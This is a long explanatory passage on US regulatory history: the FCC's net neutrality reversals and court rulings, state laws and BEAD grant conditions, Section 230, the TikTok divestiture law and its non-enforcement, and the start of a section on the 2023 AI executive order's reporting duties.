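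In March 2002 the FCC voted three to one that internet access over cable lines was solely an information service. Brand X, a small California internet provider, wanted the opposite ruling, which would have made cable companies common carriers and required them to let it use their lines. The case reached the Supreme Court, which upheld the FCC six to three in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X* (June 2005). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a car dealer "offers" cars and does not separately offer engines, so the FCC could reasonably say that a cable company offers internet access without separately offering transmission. Justice Antonin Scalia answered in dissent that a pizzeria that brings pizzas to your house can't deny that it offers delivery.

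Thomas found the word "offering" ambiguous, so under *Chevron* deference the FCC's reasonable reading prevailed, without his deciding which comparison was better. He added that an agency could later change its reading if it explained why. The FCC did so repeatedly over the next two decades. In 2020, Thomas wrote that he regretted the decision.

### Rules without reclassification, 2005–2014

In August 2005 the FCC gave telephone companies' broadband lines the same lightly regulated classification and published four nonbinding principles of internet openness. Two years later, reporters confirmed that Comcast, the largest cable company, was secretly interrupting uploads by people using BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. In August 2008 the FCC's Republican chairman, Kevin Martin, joined two Democrats in a 3–2 vote ordering Comcast to stop. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in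 Washington unanimously overturned the order in April 2010 because the FCC had not tied it to any power Congress had granted.

The FCC tried again in December 2010, adopting a rule by another 3–2 vote. The rule banned blocking and, on fixed lines, unreasonable discrimination between kinds of traffic. But the FCC left broadband classified as an information service because the industry and many members of Congress strongly opposed reclassification. The rule took effect in November 2011, about four years after Comcast's conduct came to light.

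Verizon sued and largely won in January 2014. The court accepted that the FCC had some authority over broadband under a provision about encouraging companies to build networks. But it held that the FCC could not impose what amounted to common-carrier duties on companies that the agency had decided were not common carriers. Only the duty to disclose network practices survived. After *Verizon v. FCC*, the FCC had to reclassify broadband before it could restore the bans.

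### Reclassification, repeal and restoration

Tom Wheeler, the Democratic chairman, first proposed a weaker rule that might have allowed some paid fast lanes. The FCC received almost four million comments, and in November 2014 President Obama publicly urged Wheeler to use Title II. On 26 February 2015 the FCC voted 3–2 to declare broadband a telecommunications service and ban blocking, slowing and paid priority. It waived most of Title II, including price regulation. The appeals court in Washington upheld the order 2–1 in June 2016, deferring to the FCC under *Chevron*.

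President Trump made Ajit Pai chairman in January 2017, and on 14 December the FCC voted 3–2 to repeal the rules and restore the old classification. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments the FCC had received were fake, with millions on each side. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (October 2019), the court in Washington upheld most of the repeal, again deferring to the FCC, a little over three years after it had approved the opposite reading of the same words. Judge Patricia Millett agreed only because she thought *Brand X* required it, and wrote that the classification no longer matched how people use broadband.

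The next reversal took longer. In a July 2021 executive order, President Biden encouraged the FCC to restore the rules, but the Senate left one FCC seat empty until September 2023, so the commissioners were split two to two. Once it had a majority, the FCC proposed new rules within a month and adopted them 3–2 on 25 April 2024. This was early enough that Congress could not use the Congressional Review Act's fast track to repeal them in 2025, but two months after the vote the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*. If the Senate had filled the seat in 2021, judges would probably have reviewed the order under the old, deferential *Chevron* test.

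| Date | FCC action | Vote | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Classified cable broadband as an information service | 3–1 | Supreme Court upheld it, June 2005 |
| August 2008 | Ordered Comcast to stop interfering with BitTorrent | 3–2 | Appeals court cancelled it, April 2010 |
| December 2010 | Banned blocking and discrimination without reclassifying | 3–2 | Appeals court struck down both bans, January 2014 |
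| February 2015 | Reclassified broadband and imposed three bans | 3–2 | Appeals court upheld it, June 2016 |
| December 2017 | Repealed the bans and the reclassification | 3–2 | Appeals court upheld most of it, October 2019 |
| April 2024 | Restored the 2015 approach | 3–2 | Appeals court suspended it, August 2024, and set it aside, January 2025 |

Federal bans on blocking were in force for only about five of those 22 years, from November 2011 to January 2014 and from June 2015 to June 2018.

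### The Sixth Circuit's reading

Provider associations challenged the 2024 order in several appeals courts, and a lottery sent the cases to the Sixth Circuit. The Sixth Circuit (2024) briefly froze the order in July and then suspended it on 1 August, so it never took effect. The judges thought the major questions doctrine probably barred the order. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton added that the providers' reading of the statute was the better one and had been in place for all but three of the previous 28 years.

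A different Sixth Circuit panel set the order aside on 2 January 2025 in *In re MCP No. 185*. Judge Richard Griffin wrote for all three judges that they could "end the FCC's vacillations" by deciding for themselves what the 1996 definitions mean. The providers had argued that *Brand X* already settled the case in their favour, since *Loper Bright* left earlier *Chevron* rulings standing. Griffin disagreed, reasoning that *Loper Bright* protected only rulings on specific agency actions, and that *Brand X* had approved the 2002 order, whereas the 2024 order took the opposite position.

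Griffin then read the phrase "offering of a capability" to mean that a company can sell an information service without retrieving or processing information itself, so long as it gives customers the ability to do so. On this reading, broadband qualifies because it lets customers retrieve films from Netflix's computers and posts from Facebook's. The FCC objected that this logic would make the telephone an information service too, because a caller also gets information from whoever answers. Griffin replied that "information" in the statute means knowledge recorded in some form, such as data on a computer, whereas a phone company transmits speech as people produce it. The FCC pointed to voicemail and call menus, which do let callers reach stored data. This was its best argument, because it suggested that Griffin's reading would still cover telephone service, which the statute's authors regarded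 as telecommunications.

Griffin also relied on history. Congress wrote in 1996 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", and the FCC began classifying internet access as an information service in 1998. The FCC also classified a form of telephone-line broadband as a telecommunications service that year, but in his view that classification covered only the line to the customer's home, which a separate company usually sold. He did not rely on the major questions doctrine, because he thought the statute's text was clear enough without it.

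The ruling ended a pattern in which each new FCC majority could win in court with its own reading of the ambiguous definitions, because judges deferred to the agency. Judges now choose the reading themselves, so a change of commissioners gives them no reason to change it. The law firm Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* notes that Justice Neil Gorsuch had cited net neutrality in *Loper Bright* as an example of the instability deference caused. Providers now have stability as good as a favourable statute would give them, without a vote in Congress.

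The Sixth Circuit's interpretation is less settled than a statute, however, because it does not bind the other appeals courts and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question since *Brand X*. The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2025. In August, the public interest groups defending the rules announced that they would not go to the Supreme Court, although they called the decision "spectacularly wrong", according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185*. Their choice leaves a small opening for a later FCC to adopt the rules again and hope that the lottery assigns the case to a more favorable court, but the agency would risk several years of work.

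### The 2016 broadband privacy rule

Congress intervened once, to cancel a related privacy rule. The FCC's 2015 reclassification of broadband had made providers common carriers, which the Federal Trade Commission, the privacy regulator for most industries, has no power over. It had also placed them under a Title II duty to protect customers' information. In October 2016 the FCC voted 3–2 to require providers to get a customer's consent before using or selling sensitive data, including browsing history and location.

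The broadband privacy rule came late enough in the Obama presidency for the new Congress to overturn it under the Congressional Review Act. The Senate disapproved it 50–48 on 23 March 2017, and the House agreed 215–205 five days later. President Trump signed the resolution on 3 April, ten weeks after taking office and before the rule's consent requirement had taken effect. His appointees did not end the 2015 net neutrality rules until almost 17 months after his inauguration, because they had to go through the ordinary repeal procedure.

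Congress's repeal of the FCC's broadband privacy rule was quicker than the FCC's own repeal of net neutrality, and it did more lasting damage to the agency's authority. When Pai's FCC repealed the net neutrality rules, it left the agency's powers as they were, so a later majority could adopt the rules again in 2024. Congress repealed the privacy rule under the Congressional Review Act, which bars the FCC from adopting a similar one without a new law. Maine enacted its own broadband privacy law in 2019.

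### Why Congress never settled it

The December 2017 repeal was itself a rule, so net neutrality's supporters tried to use the same act against it. A resolution, if enacted, would have revived the 2015 order and stopped the FCC from repealing it in the same way. On 16 May 2018 the Senate passed one 52–47, with three Republicans joining the Democrats. The House's Republican leaders refused to hold a vote, supporters could not collect the 218 signatures needed to force one, and the resolution expired with that Congress. President Trump would probably have vetoed it even if the House had passed it.

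Democrats won the House that November, and on 10 April 2019 the House voted 232–190 to pass the Save the Internet Act, which would have restored the 2015 order by statute. One Republican voted for it. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, called the bill "dead on arrival", and the Senate never took it up.

Most members of both parties said they opposed blocking, but the parties disagreed about how much power the FCC should have over future problems, including prices. In January 2015, Republican committee leaders circulated a draft law that banned blocking, slowing and paid priority but barred the FCC from using Title II. According to the Congressional Research Service, several bills in 2019 would also have written basic protections into law while keeping the lighter classification. A Democratic bill in 2022 would have declared broadband a telecommunications service.

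Judicial deference to the FCC made compromise in Congress less attractive, because a party that lost there could wait for the next presidential election and get most of what it wanted from three commissioners. Democrats can no longer do this after *Loper Bright* and might now accept a weaker statute, but broadband providers have little reason to offer one after winning in court. Providers might change their minds if more states passed net neutrality laws, as food companies did after Vermont passed its labelling law.

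### What happened to investment

The two sides of the FCC disagreed about whether Title II had discouraged companies from building networks. The economist Hal Singer calculated that the twelve largest providers spent 5.6% less on capital projects in 2016 than in 2014. Free Press, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, found that publicly traded providers spent about 5% more in the two years after the 2015 vote than in the two years before it.

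Singer and Free Press counted different spending. Singer excluded AT&T's spending in Mexico and on DirecTV, a satellite television company it bought in 2015, and the phones that Sprint leased to customers and recorded as capital spending. Free Press mostly used the totals companies reported. Singer's adjustments make sense, because American broadband rules would hardly affect a Mexican mobile network. But neither comparison shows what providers would have spent without the order, and network spending rises and falls with each generation of equipment.

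George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank that generally opposes such regulation, estimated in 2017 that the threat of reclassification had cut telecommunications investment by 20 to 30 percent a year from 2011 to 2015. He compared telecommunications with other industries whose investment had followed a similar path. Ford measured from 2010, when the FCC first raised the idea, so most of his period came before any reclassification. He also assumed that the other industries would have continued to track telecommunications through the recovery from a deep recession. Christopher Hooton, an economist at a trade group for internet companies, found no measurable effect in *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate*.

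Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared wealthy countries instead and found that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks by more than a fifth. This finding is harder to dismiss because it covers many countries over many years. But most European countries came under the same EU regulation at about the same time, so its effect is difficult to separate from other changes in Europe.

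Any effect on American investment was probably too small to distinguish from ordinary swings in spending. By the industry's count, investment rose in 2018, when the repeal took effect, and fell in 2019. The Title II rules lasted three years and did not regulate prices, and after the 2016 election providers could expect their repeal. Companies planning networks to last decades had little reason to change their plans for such rules, so this period provides little evidence of what permanent rules would do.

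### State laws

Washington State passed the first state net neutrality law in March 2018. California's, which Governor Jerry Brown signed that September, went further than the 2015 order by banning some forms of zero-rating, in which a provider exempts favoured apps from a customer's data limit. The Justice Department sued within hours, and California agreed not to enforce the law while the *Mozilla* case was pending.

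Pai's order had forbidden states to write their own rules. In *Mozilla*, two of the three judges struck down that part. They reasoned that because the FCC had concluded it lacked the power to impose net neutrality, it also lacked the power to impose a blanket ban on state rules. The Biden administration dropped the federal lawsuit against California's net neutrality law in February 2021. A judge refused the industry's request to block the law, and it took effect on 25 March. The Ninth Circuit unanimously upheld that refusal in January 2022. By then AT&T had ended its zero-rating deals with outside companies nationwide, saying it could not run them everywhere except California.

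New York won a similar case in 2024, over a law requiring cheap broadband for poor households, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. A light federal classification therefore reduces FCC regulation of providers but also weakens the FCC's power to protect them from state regulation. In September 2026 a cable industry group argued that the FCC could still stop states from regulating broadband prices, as Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports.

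The Commerce Department has meanwhile used grant conditions to try to stop states from enforcing net neutrality rules, which the FCC could not do through regulation. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs BEAD, a broadband construction programme that Congress created in 2021. In revised grant terms of November 2025, NTIA (2025) required each state to promise not to enforce net neutrality or price rules against any provider that receives the money. The promise, called Condition 50, applies everywhere the provider operates in the state, even where it gets no grant. NTIA argued that state rules deter investment and so endanger the funded projects. It cited studies including one by Ford and the one by Briglauer's group, neither of which measured the effect of American state laws. It also argued that letting states regulate broadband prices would contradict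 Congress's intent, because Congress had forbidden NTIA to do so.

States must copy the promise word for word into their contracts with providers, who can then enforce it, according to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026). The promise generally lasts until ten years after the year a project closes. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, puts the total for California at 14 years and lists Comcast, AT&T and Verizon among the main recipients. The condition would therefore suspend California's law for many of the companies that the law was meant to restrain.

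California was the last state to accept its award, about $1.4 billion (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). In a letter of 2 November 2026, quoted in Community Networks' *California Tells NTIA* (2026), the state's utilities commission accepted the award but denied that it had agreed to stop following state law. It said that the net neutrality statute makes any waiver of its provisions void, that the commission cannot bind other state officials, and that it will sign contracts with providers only if it and NTIA resolve their disagreements. NTIA was not persuaded, and a spokesperson said the award's terms were the "entire agreement" (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

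If the dispute reaches court, NTIA will have to show that Congress authorised Condition 50 by letting the agency issue guidance necessary for "timely and effective" construction. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to clearly state the conditions on grants to states, and the 2021 law has no provision on net neutrality. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not defer to NTIA's reading of that phrase, so the doctrine that ended the federal rules could help California keep its own.

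## The internet liability law of 1996 and the TikTok law of 2024

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, whose definitions the FCC kept reinterpreting, also contained two provisions about what people post online. One made it a crime to show minors indecent material, and the Supreme Court struck it down within seventeen months. The other, known as Section 230, protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts and is still in force thirty years later. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously, but President Trump then declined to enforce it for a year.

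### Why the indecency ban fell

Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wrote the criminal provisions of the Communications Decency Act, part of the 1996 law. They carried up to two years in prison for knowingly sending "obscene or indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, thought parents could use filtering software instead. They offered their own text as a substitute for Exon's, but Congress enacted both.

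President Clinton signed the act on 8 February 1996, and twenty organisations and individuals sued the same day. A judge blocked the "indecent" provision a week later. Congress had provided for a fast appeal to the Supreme Court, which decided *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* on 26 June 1997.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had not defined "indecent", so people could not tell what would send them to prison. Senders also had no reliable way to learn the age of someone in a chat room or on a mailing list, so a ban on reaching minors would suppress speech between adults. Websites could ask for a credit card number, but most non-commercial sites could not afford the checks. The government relied on older rulings that let the FCC police indecency on the radio. Stevens answered that radio frequencies were scarce and that listeners could stumble on a programme, whereas internet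 users rarely reached explicit material by accident. He also noted that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions before passing them.

The Court cut the words "or indecent" out of one provision, left its ban on obscenity standing, and struck down the "patently offensive" provision. Two justices would also have upheld the law for messages whose sender knows that every recipient is a minor. Nobody had challenged Section 230, which punished no speech, so it remained in force. Cox and Wyden had meant it to replace the text that the Court struck down.

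### What Section 230 protects

Cox and Wyden were responding to two court decisions. In 1991 a federal judge excused CompuServe, an online service, from liability for a defamatory post because it did not review what users wrote. In 1995 a New York judge held that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable because it removed some posts. A company that tried to clean up its message boards therefore took on more legal risk than one that ignored them.

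Section 230 removed that penalty in two ways. A court may not treat a website or a user as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. And a website is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The protection doesn't cover what a company writes itself or block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims.

A federal appeals court in Virginia read Section 230 broadly in *Zeran v. America Online* (November 1997). Someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, listing Kenneth Zeran's Seattle phone number. He received death threats, at one point about every two minutes. AOL removed the posts after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher, and that he was suing it as a distributor. Under older defamation law, a distributor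 such as a bookseller can be liable for a libel only once it knows about it. The court held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL. It reasoned that a company facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. Courts across the country followed *Zeran*, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether it was right.

Congress has narrowed the protection significantly only once. In 2016 an appeals court in Boston held that Section 230 blocked a suit against Backpage, a classified advertising site, by women whom traffickers had sold through the site as minors. Congress responded with a law, signed on 11 April 2018, that let victims sue and states prosecute in sex-trafficking cases. The law also created a federal crime of running a website to promote prostitution. The House passed it 388–25 and the Senate 97–2. Federal agents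 seized Backpage under older laws five days before the signing. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements rather than risk liability, and Congress's auditors found in 2021 that prosecutors had brought one case under the new criminal provision. Critics concluded that the law had mostly frightened the operators of lawful sites, and its record has made some members of Congress warier of piecemeal changes to Section 230.

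### A law that few defend and nobody replaces

Critics argue that Section 230 is out of date because websites have changed since 1996. About 40 million people used the internet then, and the services Congress had in mind mostly stored messages for others to read. Today's platforms choose what each user sees, and an algorithm that recommends a dangerous video to a child does more than store it. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that *Zeran* and the cases after it had gone well beyond the law's text. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a "blackout challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died copying it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, although a federal appeals court in New York had reached nearly the opposite result about Facebook in 2019. It is also unsettled whether Section 230 covers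 text written by an AI model, though Cox and Wyden have both said that it doesn't.

Defenders reply that without the protection, small sites would again have to choose between removing everything risky and reviewing nothing. They also point out that large platforms can afford lawsuits that their smaller competitors can't.

Section 230 has hardly changed since 1996 because the parties disagree about how to change it. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both called for its repeal in 2020, but for incompatible reasons. Democrats mostly want platforms to remove more harmful material, while Republicans mostly want them to remove less conservative speech. Any replacement would have to choose between these aims.

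Some members of Congress now want to force the choice with a sunset clause. In May 2024 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House commerce committee proposed ending Section 230 at the close of 2025, but their plan never reached a floor vote. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to repeal it two years after enactment. Like all pending bills, theirs will expire in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it. The sponsors expect the repeal date to make technology companies negotiate. But after the export statute lapsed in 1994, Congress took 24 years to agree on a permanent replacement, which gives reason to doubt the plan. Presidents used emergency powers to fill that gap, but they have no similar power to shield websites from private lawsuits.

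### Executive Order 13925

President Trump tried to narrow Section 230 without Congress. On 28 May 2020, two days after Twitter attached fact-checking links to his posts about mail-in voting, he signed the executive order *Preventing Online Censorship* (2020). He had no power to change the statute, and the FCC was an independent commission, so he told the Commerce Department to ask it for a new interpretation. Commerce filed its petition on 27 July. According to the White House, Commerce wanted the FCC to rule that a company loses its protection when it alters or comments on users' posts, to define "good faith" removal, and to require companies to disclose how they moderate. The law firm Cooley's *NTIA Asks FCC to Broaden Internet Platforms' Liability for Third-Party Content* (2020) warned that the change could reach review sites and gaming companies as well as social media.

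The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 and the Executive Order on Preventing Online Censorship* (2020) records that the FCC took comments for 45 days and received more than 20,000. On 15 October its chairman, Ajit Pai, announced that the agency would write rules, and his general counsel advised that it had the authority. The argument was that Section 230 is part of the Communications Act, which the FCC has general power to carry out by rule. Opponents objected that Section 230 is an instruction to judges and gives the FCC nothing to carry out. Pai never tested the argument. Trump lost the election three weeks after the announcement, and in January 2021 Pai said that he no longer had time to finish the rules.

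In December 2020 Trump also vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. President Biden revoked Trump's order on 14 May 2021, just under a year after Trump signed it. No platform had to change its conduct because of the order.

The petition's ideas may return. Brendan Carr, the FCC's current chairman, favours changes that follow the petition, according to Akin Gump's *President Trump's Freedom of Speech Order Takes Aim at Social Media, Broadcasters*. He would have a harder time in court than Pai, because after *Loper Bright* judges would interpret Section 230 themselves, starting from almost thirty years of decisions that follow *Zeran*.

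### The TikTok orders of 2020

TikTok uses an algorithm to choose which short videos each user sees. Its owner, ByteDance, has operations in China, where the law can require companies to help the intelligence services and hand over data. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect information on Americans or to influence what they watched.

On 6 August 2020 Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which he later cited for tariffs, to ban transactions with ByteDance, and gave the commerce secretary 45 days to list which ones. The list, published in September, would have removed TikTok from app stores and then barred companies from carrying its traffic. Judges blocked every part before it took effect. On 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban hours before its deadline. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone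 in Philadelphia blocked the remaining bans in a suit by three people who earned money from their TikTok videos. On 7 December Nichols also blocked those bans.

Both judges relied on the Berman Amendment, which Congress added to the emergency powers law in 1988, after customs officers had seized books from countries under embargo, and widened in 1994. It forbids the president to use emergency powers to regulate "directly or indirectly" the import or export of informational materials, such as films, photographs and artworks, in any format. Government lawyers argued that they were regulating business contracts, not videos. The judges disagreed because the amendment also covers indirect regulation, and the point of cutting off those contracts was to stop people from exchanging videos on TikTok. Daniel Bernstein had tried to use the same exemption for his encryption code in the 1990s, but failed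 because the code was under export controls. Lawyers have since debated whether the exemption would protect AI models.

Trump had signed a second order on 14 August 2020, under a law on foreign investment, telling ByteDance to give up the assets behind TikTok's American business. ByteDance challenged it, and in February 2021 the appeals court in Washington paused the case so the new administration could review the matter. Biden revoked the emergency order that June but left the second order in place. His officials negotiated with ByteDance through 2022 over safeguards that would have avoided a sale, but decided its offer was inadequate. After two and a half years, executive action had neither banned TikTok nor forced a sale.

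### The 2024 statute and the Supreme Court

Congress began with a narrow law, the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of December 2022, which required the White House budget office to write guidelines for removing the app from federal phones and computers. In March 2024 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a much stronger bill, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The House passed it 352–65 eight days later. Senators were slower to act, so House leaders gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok and attached the bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The House passed that part of the package 360–58 on 20 April, and the Senate passed the whole package 79–18 on 23 April. Biden signed it the next day, 50 days after the bill was introduced.

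The act works as follows:

1. From 19 January 2025, 270 days after signing, no company may distribute TikTok through an app store or host it on the internet in the United States.
2. The ban ends if the president determines that there has been a "qualified divestiture". The app must no longer be under a foreign adversary's control, which the act defines partly by a 20 percent ownership threshold. The sale must also rule out any "operational relationship" with the former owner, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.
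3. The president may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certifies to Congress that a sale is making progress.
4. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban. Companies face fines of up to $5,000 per user, as the reporter Charlie Savage noted. With 170 million American users, one company's fine could in theory reach $850 billion.

TikTok argued that the act violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the deadline. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the justices assumed that the First Amendment applied but found the act content-neutral, because it depended on who controlled the app and did not target any message. They therefore applied a moderately demanding test, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

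The government had offered two reasons for the act, and the Court relied on the one about data. TikTok's lawyers said that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of spying. The justices replied that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction, and that ByteDance had refused in negotiations to stop sending American data to China. They did not decide whether the fear of Chinese propaganda could justify the act. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another could call "editorial discretion".

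Congress had prepared far better for the TikTok case than for *Reno*. It regulated content in 1996 without holding a hearing. By 2024 it could cite years of failed negotiations and official findings, and the new law left speakers free to post whatever they liked on other platforms. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

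### A year without enforcement

TikTok stopped working for American users on the night of 18 January. It came back the next day, one day before Trump's inauguration, after he promised to delay the ban. He then did so through a series of orders, which he listed in *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025).

| Date of order | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
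| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The statute allowed one 90-day extension, which would have expired on 19 April 2025. Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the act, without claiming to use that extension. His last order also applied that instruction to everything companies had already done.

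An order of this kind does not remove a company's liability, and Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February. The Justice Department therefore sent companies letters of assurance. Lawfare, a website on national security law, lists ten companies that received these letters, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and T-Mobile. In the letters of 5 April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told each company that it had not violated the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. She reasoned that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign affairs, and that the act is "properly read" as not interfering with it. In the letters to Apple and Google, she also "irrevocably" gave up any claims the government might have against them.

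These letters became public in July 2025. Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, raised several objections:

- The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. If a president can set aside a trade law whenever it gets in the way of his foreign policy, he could do the same to sanctions or immigration law.
- The Supreme Court has let a president override a statute on foreign affairs in a narrow case about recognising which state controls Jerusalem. It said there that Congress keeps substantial powers in the field.
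- Judges may choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only when a statute is ambiguous. A single 90-day extension is not ambiguous.
- A later administration would probably not be bound by the promise to give up claims.

The best defence of the delays is that officials routinely choose which violations to pursue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts usually can't review an agency's decision not to act. It left open whether they can do so when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its legal duties. Five suspensions in a row of an entire act, for every company it covered, are much closer to such a policy than to a prosecutor's choice of which cases to bring. Bondi also went beyond declining to sue by telling companies that they had broken no law when they did what the act forbids. In Justice Jackson's terms, Trump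 was acting against the express will of Congress, where a president's power is weakest. But a court can apply Jackson's framework only if someone is able to bring a case.

### The joint venture and the government phones

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the final suspension ran out. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, together own 45 percent of the new American company. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third. ByteDance keeps just under 20 percent, below the act's threshold. The price valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns from advertising in a year.

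The algorithm is the weak point in the deal. The new company licenses it from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, with Oracle checking for interference. Trump had already determined in September 2025 that this arrangement would be a qualified divestiture, because the new company would run the algorithm itself. Critics answer that a licence is a continuing relationship over the algorithm, which the act specifically names. The Supreme Court had upheld that part of the act because ByteDance used Americans' data to train the algorithm in China. Retraining addresses that concern, but it's less clear that it satisfies the text of the act. The act leaves the determination to the president, so Trump, who wanted the deal, also decided whether it qualified.

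Something similar happened to the 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices, which has no exception for a divestiture. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 16 July, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), that the ban no longer covers the American app. The 2022 act names TikTok and any successor "developed or provided" by ByteDance or by a company it owns. The office read "owned" to mean controlled. It pointed out that nobody says a small shareholder owns Meta, that the 2024 act tolerates foreign stakes below 20 percent, and that a minority owner can't order a company to hand over data. It conceded that Congress might have left out the divestiture exception on purpose.

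Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that Congress banned TikTok by name and that users never had to download a new app. The lawyers' reading of "owned" is defensible, but their reading of "developed" is less convincing. They treat software that ByteDance wrote as no longer its work because another company is retraining part of it. For the facts, they relied on a letter from the new company's general counsel. On 10 August 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, withdrew the guidelines that had carried out the ban (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). Congress had ordered his office to write them and has not repealed that order. Members of Congress who think the lawyers are wrong would need to pass another law, which Trump could veto.

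### Who can bring a case

Most people harmed by the delays could not sue over them, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own. On 5 March 2026 two investors in TikTok's competitors brought *Tan v. Trump* (2026) in the appeals court in Washington, arguing that the government's failure to follow the law had hurt those companies. They are challenging the extensions, the order not to enforce the law and the sale itself. They later asked to add a former TikTok employee, under a pseudonym, who alleges that the American business still depends heavily on ByteDance. At the end of March the Justice Department said it planned to ask the court to dismiss the case. Even a complete victory would come long after the year in which the law went unenforced.

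Section 230 does not depend on the president's support, and the last two presidents both wanted it repealed. A website that is sued raises it as a defence, and the judge must apply it whatever the attorney general thinks. The TikTok act, by contrast, relied on the attorney general, who works for the president, to enforce it. In his September 2025 order, Trump described any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the act as an encroachment on his powers. Congress could have let competitors sue the app stores, or let state attorneys general seek the fines, but it did neither.

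The act still made Apple and Google remove an app with 170 million American users for almost four weeks, and ByteDance gave up majority ownership, which the 2020 orders had never achieved. Companies took the fines seriously because a later president might enforce them. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek civil penalties, so Apple's and Google's conduct in early 2025 remains open to challenge until 2030, a year after the next president takes office. A new attorney general who sought the penalties would first have to persuade a judge that Bondi's letters did not bind the government.

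## The 2023 AI executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule

No federal statute regulated frontier AI when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but one section placed duties on private companies. The Commerce Department used that section to collect reports from companies until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A week before the revocation, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips and models almost everywhere. Trump's officials withdrew the rule before anyone had to comply. Other Biden-era AI policies continued in altered form after Biden left office, including a government testing centre for AI models and limits on selling advanced chips to China.

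### The reports on large training runs

The order gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), each company had to report:

- its training plans and how it protects training from sophisticated attackers;
- who holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let whoever has them run it, and how the company guards them;
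- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, including tests of whether it helps people make biological weapons, finds flaws in software or can copy itself.

Until Commerce settled on a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

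Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine or up to a year in prison. An earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, so the department did not have to write a rule first. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the order. That is very quick for federal regulation, although ChatGPT had by then been available for almost fourteen months.

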